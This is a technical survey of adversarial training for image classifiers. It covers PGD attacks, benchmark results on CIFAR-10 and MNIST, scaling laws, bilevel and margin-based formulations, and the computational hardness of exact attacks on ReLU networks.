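PGD can miss a much higher maximum in all 100,000 restarts if it reaches that maximum from only a small fraction $p$ of the starting points. The probability that every run misses it is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, which is close to zero if $p$ is one in ten thousand but about 90% if $p$ is one in a million. Such a small fraction is plausible in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, $p$ is already about one in a million if PGD reaches the maximum only when 20 particular pixel values each start in the correct half of their range. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with much larger losses may exist, and claim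 only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues defined a weaker kind of security, against first-order adversaries, which are attackers that use only the value of the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attacker would find much better maxima than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order adversary.

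"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares defending against attackers who use only gradients to cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. An attacker with unlimited time could still try every key. Similarly, a higher maximum of the loss would be harmless if no practical method could find it. The paper limits the attacker's information instead of its computing time because the computational difficulty of many machine-learning problems is still poorly understood. It chooses gradients because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on them. Attackers who can't see the network have even less to work with, because they must query it or craft their perturbations on a different network.

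This weakens the guarantee that made the min-max formula attractive, because a small loss under PGD rules out other attacks only if the conjecture is true. The analogy is also imperfect, since an attacker who has the network's parameters can use methods that don't rely on gradients.

On the defender's side, Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's classical theorem to argue that a gradient step on the perturbed images lowers the adversarial loss. They acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold, because PGD finds only approximate maxima and the networks contain units that aren't smooth, so they again relied on experiments. The loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training on both datasets, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. They ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new random start.

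A falling training loss is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because it is measured only against the attack used in training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack and 0.0% under PGD. Training had made the one-step attack ineffective without making the network robust. The steady fall in loss under PGD training is therefore evidence of robustness only if stronger attacks don't cause a similar collapse in accuracy.

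### The trained models

Mądry and colleagues therefore tested their networks with longer searches than they had used in training. Each attack below had full access to the network. When an attack uses several starts, an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails to make the network misclassify it.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
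| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% | |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% | |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% | |

On MNIST, a search fifty times as long as the one used in training lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered it by 4.2 points. These drops are small, but they show that the training attack overstated the networks' robustness. They are compatible with the tightly clustered losses, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted class of an image close to the decision boundary. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which maximises a different loss, did no better than the strongest PGD attack on either dataset.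 Perturbations made on a separately trained copy of the network were much weaker, leaving at least 95.7% accuracy on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under the 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues argue that a boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side must be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

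The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. The layer subtracted a threshold from each pixel and set negative results to zero. A perturbation has no effect on a pixel that stays below the threshold, which is a real source of robustness. But the gradient is also zero there, so PGD gets no indication of which way to push the pixel, even when a large enough push would cross the threshold. The MNIST figures may therefore overstate the network's robustness more than the CIFAR-10 figures do. Thresholds can't fully explain the MNIST results, though, because PGD fooled a network with similar hand-built features on every test image.

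They also invited outsiders to attack the networks. According to their *mnist challenge* page, they released the parameters of the MNIST network in October 2017 and accepted new attacks until May 2022.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, provides an independent test of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). In late 2020, the leaderboard listed the model at 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported three years earlier. The clean accuracy differs slightly from theirs, so it may not be exactly the same network. Four other published defences on the list scored below 2% under AutoAttack.

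This is probably the best evidence for the 2017 view, because it comes from attacks that Mądry and colleagues didn't design. It supports the view for networks trained this way, but doesn't show that a short PGD attack is a reliable test of every network. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample. A large network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the paper's stronger set of attacks.

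### What the same recipe has achieved since

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out how far adversarial training could go. They still used PGD for the attacker, with 10 steps of size 2/255, and SGD for the defender, with momentum, which makes each update continue partly in the direction of earlier ones. A network with 36 million parameters reached 50.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same network reached 58.41% when they added 500,000 photographs from another collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier.

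They also tried larger networks of up to 267 million parameters, a smoother activation function, and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the parameters from training as the final model. By combining such changes, they raised robust accuracy from the previous best of 53.74% to 57.20% without extra data, and from 59.53% to 65.88% with it. Using more than 10 PGD steps brought no significant improvement. Using fewer than 7 often produced gradient masking, where the model's gradients become a poor guide for finding attacks and the model looks more robust than it is.

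Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) scaled up the same approach in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also used 10 PGD steps and SGD with momentum, together with a loss called TRADES that many recent researchers prefer:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two such lists differ. The attacker tries to change the model's output as much as possible, and the defender lowers the sum of the loss on the clean image and $\beta$ times that change. This differs slightly from the original min-max problem but has the same structure, and the inner search still uses PGD.

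Seven of every eight of their training images came from image-generating models, and the rest were real CIFAR-10 images. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The balance between network size and data also mattered. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on a larger dataset with the same computing budget as the previous record holder, reached 71.59% robust accuracy. That was about a point more than the record holder, which had 267 million parameters.

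Generated images helped even more with vision transformers, a different architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches and usually needs a lot of data. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such network had 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when it trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 73.77% when nine in ten of its training images were generated. Under AutoAttack, it scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger version scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000.

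The attacker in these runs was again a 10-step search, but Wu and colleagues trained the defender with Lion, another gradient-based optimiser, because SGD reached only 75.06% clean accuracy on the transformer, against 94.35% with Lion. On a conventional network, the two optimisers had almost equal robust accuracy, at 67.31% and 67.42%. The choice of gradient method can therefore make a large difference to the defender, depending on the architecture.

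*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) has the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard. It takes the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, leaves the parameters unchanged, and adds an operation before each activation function that replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. This removes small variations, which an attacker could use, and raised the score from 73.71% to 75.28%, so the record doesn't come from PGD and SGD alone.

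There is also some reason to doubt the last point and a half. Amini and colleagues note that the operation is hard to train with because its gradient is zero for values near the average, and zero gradients can also hinder an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks their network as the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, judging by AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two rankings may differ because RobustBench also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model.

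| Work | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | Generated images | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues | As Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.60% | 75.28% |

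All the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted in July 2026 date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard's record has stood for about two years. Wu and colleagues' score, which they measured themselves, would not have beaten it. Amini and colleagues' records on harder datasets are lower, at 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the usual budget is only 4/255.

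Between 2017 and 2025 the training attack went from 7 steps to 10, while robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 points. Nearly all of the gain must have come from changes on the defender's side, such as more data, larger networks, a different loss and longer training. This is a good argument that the attack wasn't limiting robustness. But the finding that extra steps don't help leaves open whether training against the true worst case would, because a longer PGD search can fail in the same places as a short one.

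### The limits of scale

Robust models still make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were 7.59 points less accurate on average. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

Gowal and colleagues already suspected in 2020 that fundamentally new techniques might be necessary. Bartoldson and colleagues put numbers on this by fitting a formula to the results of many training runs. If the generated images were perfect, the formula for the loss would be

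$$\mathcal{L}(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. More parameters and more images shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. They estimate that this floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which is hundreds of millions of times more than their best run used. This is a very long extrapolation from networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, so the exact level of the plateau is uncertain.

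They also investigated why the floor isn't zero. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network had misclassified. The people often misclassified them too, averaging 25 points lower than on the clean versions. The researchers judged that 727 of the perturbed images no longer clearly showed their original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others looked like a different class. In these cases the attacker has changed the correct answer, so it makes little sense to call the network's response an error.

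If people got all the remaining test images right, their accuracy on the full perturbed set would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. This is a generous assumption, and the perturbations targeted the network, not people. Without the 727 invalid images, the estimate for people is 96.46% and the network's score is 79.49%. So invalid images explain much of the gap between the predicted plateau and 100%, but only a small part of the network's current shortfall.

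## The case for changing the problem to fit the algorithms

Both the exact theory and the defence of PGD treat the min-max problem as the target and differ over how closely training has to solve it. Other researchers change the target, because a model in training meets only the perturbation that a particular search returns, not the worst one. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, therefore replace the maximum in the objective with the search itself. Robey and colleagues keep the maximum but argue that the attacker should maximise something other than the defender's loss, so that the game is no longer zero-sum.

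### The attacker as an algorithm

Exact maximisation is NP-hard in general, so Fiez and colleagues assume an attacker with a limited computing budget. This attacker has $k$ search algorithms, runs each one on the current model and keeps the most harmful result. Let $f(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ under the perturbation $\delta$, and let $A_i(\theta, z_i)$ be the perturbation that algorithm $i$ returns when its random choices, such as the starting point, are $z_i$. The defender minimises

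$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{i \le k} f\big(\theta, A_i(\theta, z_i)\big)\Big].$$

With $k=1$, this describes training against one search run per image, and with $k=20$ it could describe training against 20 random restarts. The maximum is now over a short list, so it is easy to compute.

The guarantee needs two sets of smoothness assumptions. The loss must be bounded by a constant $B$, and its value, gradient and second derivatives may change only at limited rates, which are $G$, $L$ and $\rho$ respectively. The algorithms must also respond smoothly to the model. When $\theta$ changes, the perturbation may change at a rate of at most $G'$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ at a rate of at most $L'$. The loss after the attack is then smooth in $\theta$, with constants

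$$\hat G = G(1+G'), \qquad \hat L = L(1+G')^2 + GL'.$$

The maximum over algorithms can add kinks to $g$, but only ones where the slope jumps up, and SGD can handle these. Fiez and colleagues prove that SGD finds a near-stationary point, meaning one close to a point where $g$ has a slope of at most $\tau$, within about $16B\hat L\hat G^2/\tau^4$ updates. (Most papers write $\epsilon$ for this tolerance, but here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.) Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by 16. In expectation, a smoothed version of $g$ falls almost steadily during training, so training can't cycle as exact alternating play does in the linear game.

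The constants can be enormous, though. For $T$ steps of plain gradient ascent with step size $\alpha$, the proven bound on $G'$ is $(1+\alpha L)^T$. If $\alpha L = 0.5$ and $T = 10$, this is about 58, which makes the bound on the number of updates more than ten million times larger than for an attack that ignores the model. The bound on $G'$ would grow linearly in $T$ if the loss were concave in the perturbation, but it isn't for neural networks. Fiez and colleagues believe that real problems rarely show the exponential growth. On an MNIST network, they measured the size of the gradient of $g$ for attacks of 20 to 100 steps, and it grew much more slowly than exponentially.

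### Differentiating through the attack

SGD on $g$ needs the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$, including the effect of $\theta$ on the perturbation. Suppose the attack takes $K$ steps $\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \alpha\nabla_\delta f(\theta,\delta_k)$ from a start that doesn't depend on the model. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dg}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta_K) + \Big(\frac{d\delta_K}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta f(\theta,\delta_K).$$

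Ordinary adversarial training computes the first term and drops the second, because it treats the perturbed image as a fixed input. The missing derivative builds up step by step, from $d\delta_0/d\theta = 0$:

$$\frac{d\delta_{k+1}}{d\theta} = \big(I + \alpha\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} f\big)\frac{d\delta_k}{d\theta} + \alpha\nabla^2_{\delta\theta} f,$$

with the second derivatives taken at $\delta_k$. The last term is the direct effect of the model on step $k$, and the bracket carries the effects of earlier steps forward. Software doesn't form these matrices. It records the whole attack and runs backpropagation through it, a procedure known as unrolling.

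To see the size of the dropped term, let $f = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, with no limit on $\delta$. The attacker's best response is $\delta = \theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\theta^2/2$. At $\theta = 1$, the slope of this loss is 1, and an attack that starts at $\delta = 0$ with step size $\alpha = 0.5$ reaches $\delta = 0.5$ after one step and 0.875 after three.

| Attack steps | Slope without the second term | Slope with it | Slope of the true worst-case loss |
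|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.984 | 1 |

In this example, the full derivative is also the better estimate of the slope of the true worst-case loss.

The dropped term shrinks as the search improves. At a maximum inside the allowed set, $\nabla_\delta f$ is zero, so the term vanishes. At a maximum on the edge, some pixels have a nonzero gradient, but their perturbations are already at the budget's limit and don't move when the model changes slightly. Their entries in $d\delta_K/d\theta$ are therefore zero, and the term vanishes here too. It matters only for attacks that stop before reaching a maximum.

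### Sign steps and clipping

The term also vanishes, for a different reason, in the attack that most people use. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which a small change in the model almost never flips, so the perturbation almost never changes, however few steps the attack takes. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this observation about one-step attacks, and the same reasoning applies to any number of sign steps. The usual training loop therefore already computes the full derivative at almost every $\theta$, and the method of Fiez and colleagues gives a different result only if one changes the attack.

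But the derivative does not account for sign flips, and the smoothness assumptions fail where they occur. Take the loss $2 + \theta\delta + \delta^3$ with a budget of 1 and a single sign step of size 1 from $\delta = 0$. The gradient at the start is $\theta$. If $\theta = 0.01$, the attack goes to $\delta = 1$ and reaches a loss of 3.01. If $\theta = -0.01$, it goes to $\delta = -1$ and reaches 1.01. The objective $g$ jumps by 2 as $\theta$ crosses 0, so no constant $G'$ can satisfy the smoothness assumptions there.

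Projection also breaks the assumptions. Fiez and colleagues give the example $f = \theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and an attack that takes one plain gradient step from zero. The attack returns $\min(1, \alpha\theta)$. At $\theta = 1/\alpha$, where clipping starts, the slope of the loss drops from 2 to 1, creating a downward kink that the proof for SGD doesn't cover. Fiez and colleagues say that projected ascent falls outside their theory and leave it to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't cover standard PGD, and a smoothed attack would have to avoid both the sign function and hard clipping to the budget.

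The cubic example also shows a more basic problem, gradient masking, in which the model lowers the measured loss by misleading the attack's search. Moving $\theta$ from 0.01 to −0.01 lowers the measured loss from 3.01 to 1.01, but the true worst-case loss, at $\delta = 1$, falls only from 3.01 to 2.99. Ordinary training can also lead to gradient masking, but an objective built from the attack's output rewards it directly, and with a smooth attack the second term of the derivative pushes the defender towards it. Using several algorithms helps, although the guarantee still covers only the attacks included. In this example, a second run that starts at $\delta = 0.5$ finds the loss of 2.99, so the apparent gain disappears.

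### Experiments with the full derivative

Fiez and colleagues first tested their method on generative adversarial networks, where a generator produces data and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data. In the simplest version, each player has one parameter and the generator's correct value is 0. Alternating gradient steps cycle around that value forever. When the discriminator instead restarted each round and took 10 ascent steps, the generator converged to 0. It also converged without the second term of the derivative, but more slowly. Restarting the discriminator was therefore enough to stop the cycling, and adversarial training already restarts the attack for every batch.

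With 100 steps and a wider, lopsided range of starting points, neither version reached 0, although the one using the full derivative ended much closer. Both reached 0 with 1,000 steps. The new objective can have a different solution from the min-max problem, and a longer search removes the difference.

Fiez and colleagues adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 passes through the data, using an attack of 10 gradient ascent steps without signs or projection. Over five runs, training with the full derivative gave higher accuracy under attack than training with the usual partial derivative, even when the attacks were longer than the one used in training. Without projection, no fixed budget limits the perturbation, so these results are hard to compare with others. Without signs, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, so a network can weaken the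 attack just by having smaller gradients, which could explain the advantage. The advantage also held against attacks that used Adam, which rescales its steps, and this is some evidence against that explanation. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and the paper gives these results only as curves.

Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, applied the same derivative to language models. They perturbed the word vectors with one or two attack steps and penalised the resulting change in the model's output. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, their method averaged 84.5, compared with 83.8 for the best competing adversarial method and 81.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. GLUE measures performance on clean text, which they aimed to improve. On questions that people had written to fool a model, their method's accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 47.8%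 for the competing method and 46.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that a defender who anticipates the attack is less harmed by overly strong perturbations, and so fits the clean data better. Training loss was indeed lower than with the competing method. Lower loss is useful for language tasks, but it is ambiguous evidence of robustness, because a model can also lower its loss by making the attack milder.

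Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant test for image classifiers. They wanted to improve training with one-step attacks, which takes little compute but can lead to catastrophic overfitting. They replaced the sign step with a step along the gradient itself, so that the perturbation responds to the model, and added an approximation of the second term to the update, with a small weight. Their approximation includes only the pixels strictly inside their limits, since the others don't move, and they assume that the loss has no curvature in the perturbation.

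The table gives results for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes, averaged over ten runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same budget in training and testing.

| Training attack | Clean, budget 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 23.1 |
| One sign step with gradient alignment | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 75.3 |
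| Two PGD steps | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 61.4 |

Gradient alignment is a penalty that keeps the gradient's direction similar across the allowed set. The new method gained about two points over it at the smaller budget and 3.5 over two PGD steps, but lost some clean accuracy. These comparisons change both the attack and the derivative, so they don't isolate the effect of the second term. However, Zhang and colleagues report that a suitable weight on that term helps prevent catastrophic overfitting. They prove convergence at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ in the number of updates $T$, under assumptions on the bias of the approximate gradient.

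Unrolling a longer attack takes a lot of computation and memory. Zuo and colleagues report little overhead, but they needed only a step or two. Fiez and colleagues put the computation at no more than about twice that of running the attack and evaluating the loss, but the software must also store a record of every step. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), which studies a related problem where a classifier runs a small optimisation on each input, notes that this record grows linearly with the number of steps. Implicit differentiation, an alternative, uses constant memory because it needs only the final point. But it assumes that the search has nearly converged, and it gives the derivative of the converged solution instead of the truncated run, so it abandons the main idea of modelling the search as it is.

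### The wrong loss for the attacker

Writing the attack as a separate problem inside the defender's problem also lets the two players have different losses. This is natural if the attacker has its own aims. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), for example, models an adversary who generates data to evade a classifier and has its own loss function. Robey and colleagues use different losses for another reason. Their attacker seeks classification errors, as in the standard theory, but they argue that cross-entropy is a poor way to find them.

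Cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the error rate, so raising it needn't cause an error. Robey and colleagues show how an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can fail, using a linear classifier with three classes. The classifier gives an input $(x_1, x_2)$ the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The input $(0,-1)$ has scores $(1, 0, 0)$, and its correct class is class 1. The attacker may move the input by up to 0.8 in any direction.

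| Attacker's goal | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Class 1, correct |
| Largest lead for a wrong class | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Class 3, wrong |

Cross-entropy depends on the total probability of all the wrong classes. The first attacker therefore uses the whole budget to lower the score of the right class, which leaves the two wrong classes tied slightly below it. The second attacker uses part of the budget to raise the score of one wrong class, which is enough to put it above the right class. Exactly maximizing cross-entropy thus fails to find an adversarial example here, even though one exists. This failure depends on the shape of the budget. If the attacker could change each coordinate separately by up to 0.8, the type of budget used in most image work, both attackers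 would change every coordinate by 0.8 and cause an error.

The mismatch between loss and error also has limits. A correct answer among $K$ classes gives the true class a probability of at least $1/K$, so its cross-entropy is at most $\log K$, or 2.30 for ten classes. Any perturbation with a higher loss must cause an error. If the highest loss is below $\log 2$, or 0.69, no error is possible. An attacker that maximises the loss can therefore miss an available error only on images whose highest loss is between $\log 2$ and $\log K$. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without an error, but this requires the number of classes to grow without limit. With two classes the two bounds are equal, so the argument doesn't affect the linear game that Balcan and colleagues analysed.

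They also claim that the surrogate loss voids all guarantees for the defender, which seems too strong. If the attacker finds the true maximum of the cross-entropy, that maximum is at least as large as the cross-entropy at any perturbation that causes an error, which is at least $\log 2$. Dividing the maximum by $\log 2$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case error, and a defender who lowers the maximum lowers the bound. The bound is loose because it may count a perturbation that causes no error. Their claim fits real training better, since the search there is approximate, but an approximate search loses the guarantee for any choice of loss.

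### Two objectives

The remedy is to let the attacker maximise the lead of a wrong class over the right one. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the score of class $j$, and define $M_\theta(x,y)_j = f_\theta(x)_j - f_\theta(x)_y$. The formulation of Robey and colleagues is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ M_\theta(x+\delta, y)_j .$$

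The defender still minimises cross-entropy. If the largest lead of a wrong class over the correct one is positive, $\delta^*$ causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. Maximising the lead is therefore equivalent to maximising the error itself, and the search is the only approximation. For a linear classifier with a per-pixel budget, maximising the lead also restores a formula for the worst case, since the worst lead of class $j$ is its current lead plus $\epsilon\|w_j - w_y\|_1$, where $w_j$ contains the weights of class $j$.

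For a neural network, Robey and colleagues run a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keep the perturbation that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. They call this the Best Targeted Attack, or BETA. Training then takes one step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation. A variant uses all the perturbations and gives more weight to those with larger leads, which makes the problem smoother and wastes less computation.

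Ordinary adversarial training can ignore how $\delta^*$ changes with the model, because the attacker and defender share a loss and that term of the gradient is zero at an exact maximum. In this formulation, $\delta^*$ is optimal for a different function from the one the defender differentiates, so the cross-entropy can still have a slope in the directions in which $\delta^*$ moves when the model changes. The training algorithm still holds $\delta^*$ fixed, so it doesn't follow the exact gradient of its own objective even if the attack is perfect. The error may be small with a per-pixel budget, because pixels at their limits don't move.

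### Results and cost

Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with five methods. Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the table shows the lowest of the five results. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy during training, and "last" is the final one. The step count for BETA assumes one search for each of the nine wrong classes.

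| Training method | Attack steps per image | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps per class | 45 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps per class | 90 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps per class | 180 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

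At the best checkpoint, BETA with 10 steps per class has robust accuracy less than a point above PGD's and half a point below MART's, though its clean accuracy is higher than theirs. At the last checkpoint, its robust accuracy is almost five points above PGD's because it hardly falls late in training. BETA's main benefit is therefore the absence of robust overfitting, which early stopping largely prevents in the other methods.

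Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong surrogate. The experiment is consistent with this, but BETA also searches nine times as long as PGD with the same number of steps, and from a separate start for each class. The table doesn't include PGD with 90 steps or nine restarts, which would help to separate the effect of the objective from that of the longer search. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their training needs much more computation than PGD or TRADES, and describe the choice as a trade-off between speed and performance.

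The margin objective has a clearer advantage for testing, where the extra computation matters less. On nine strong published models, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time.

Later work has added little independent evidence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same derivation in almost the same words, so it isn't a separate test. The far more robust networks of Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES loss, in which both players compete over a single quantity. Their results show that a shared objective wasn't what kept the smaller networks' robust accuracy in the forties, though they aren't evidence against using two objectives.

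## How close projected gradient descent comes to the worst case

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Measuring the error requires solving the attacker's problem exactly, which researchers can do for small networks. On the networks they have solved, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point to almost ten points, and the error grew with the perturbation budget. For larger networks, researchers can only compare PGD with stronger attacks. Recent comparisons on CIFAR-10 revealed errors of two to six points, and the error can be far larger when a network's gradients are misleading.

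### Why the exact attack is hard

Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input $z$ into $\max(0, z)$. Each unit is either active and passes its input through unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0. If we fix which units are active, the scores are linear in the image, and we can find the worst perturbation quickly by solving a linear program. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive states.

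Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to verify, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP. Their proof converts each instance of 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of $k$ variables so that $n$ clauses all hold, where a clause holds if at least one of its three alternatives does.

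A slightly simplified version of the construction shows what this has to do with attacks. Give each variable one pixel with value 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, so the attacker can set it anywhere from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", one ReLU is enough to compute

$$1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - (x_1 + (1-x_2) + x_3)\big),$$

which is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. The sum over all clauses is $n$ when every clause holds. The attacker could cheat with values such as 0.5, so two more units per pixel compute $\max(0, c-x) + \max(0, x-1+c)$ for a small constant $c$. This sum reaches $c$ only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. The total score can therefore reach $n + kc$ only if the puzzle has a solution. If the network gives a wrong answer at that score, finding an adversarial example means solving the puzzle. (Katz and colleagues require only that the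 second sum lie between 0 and $c$, which $x = 0.5$ also satisfies. Requiring it to equal $c$ repairs the step.)

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU classifier can be attacked within a per-pixel budget is NP-complete, and that deciding whether no such attack exists is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness to networks with a single hidden layer and one output, so depth isn't the cause.

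These results concern the hardest possible networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) claims that this hardness survives small random changes to the weights. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the theorem rules out an exact method that is efficient on average when independent random noise is added to every parameter, unless NP problems have efficient randomised algorithms. Soltanalian used language models heavily to explore the proof and draft the paper, so the result needs an independent check. Even if it holds, it doesn't establish how hard a typical trained network is to verify.

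### How an exact solver works

A network with one input and three hidden units is enough to show both how PGD fails and how a solver succeeds. Let the attacker choose a change $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and let the hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \max(0, \delta), \quad h_2 = \max(0, \delta - 0.5), \quad h_3 = \max(0, -\delta - 0.6).$$

In an example with two classes, the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is $-0.6 + h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$. This difference has a local peak of −0.1 at $\delta = 0.5$, where the classifier is still right. At $\delta = -1$ the difference is 0.2, so the classifier is wrong.

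PGD with small steps finds this error only if it starts below −0.6, which a random start does 20% of the time. Another 50% of the time it starts above 0, climbs to 0.5 and stays near there. In the remaining 30% of cases the gradient is zero at the starting point, so PGD doesn't move.

The exact method of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, starts by computing a range $[l, u]$ for the input $z$ of each unit. Some units are always active or always inactive within the budget and need no further attention. For each of the others, they add a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the unit's output $h$:

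$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a).$$

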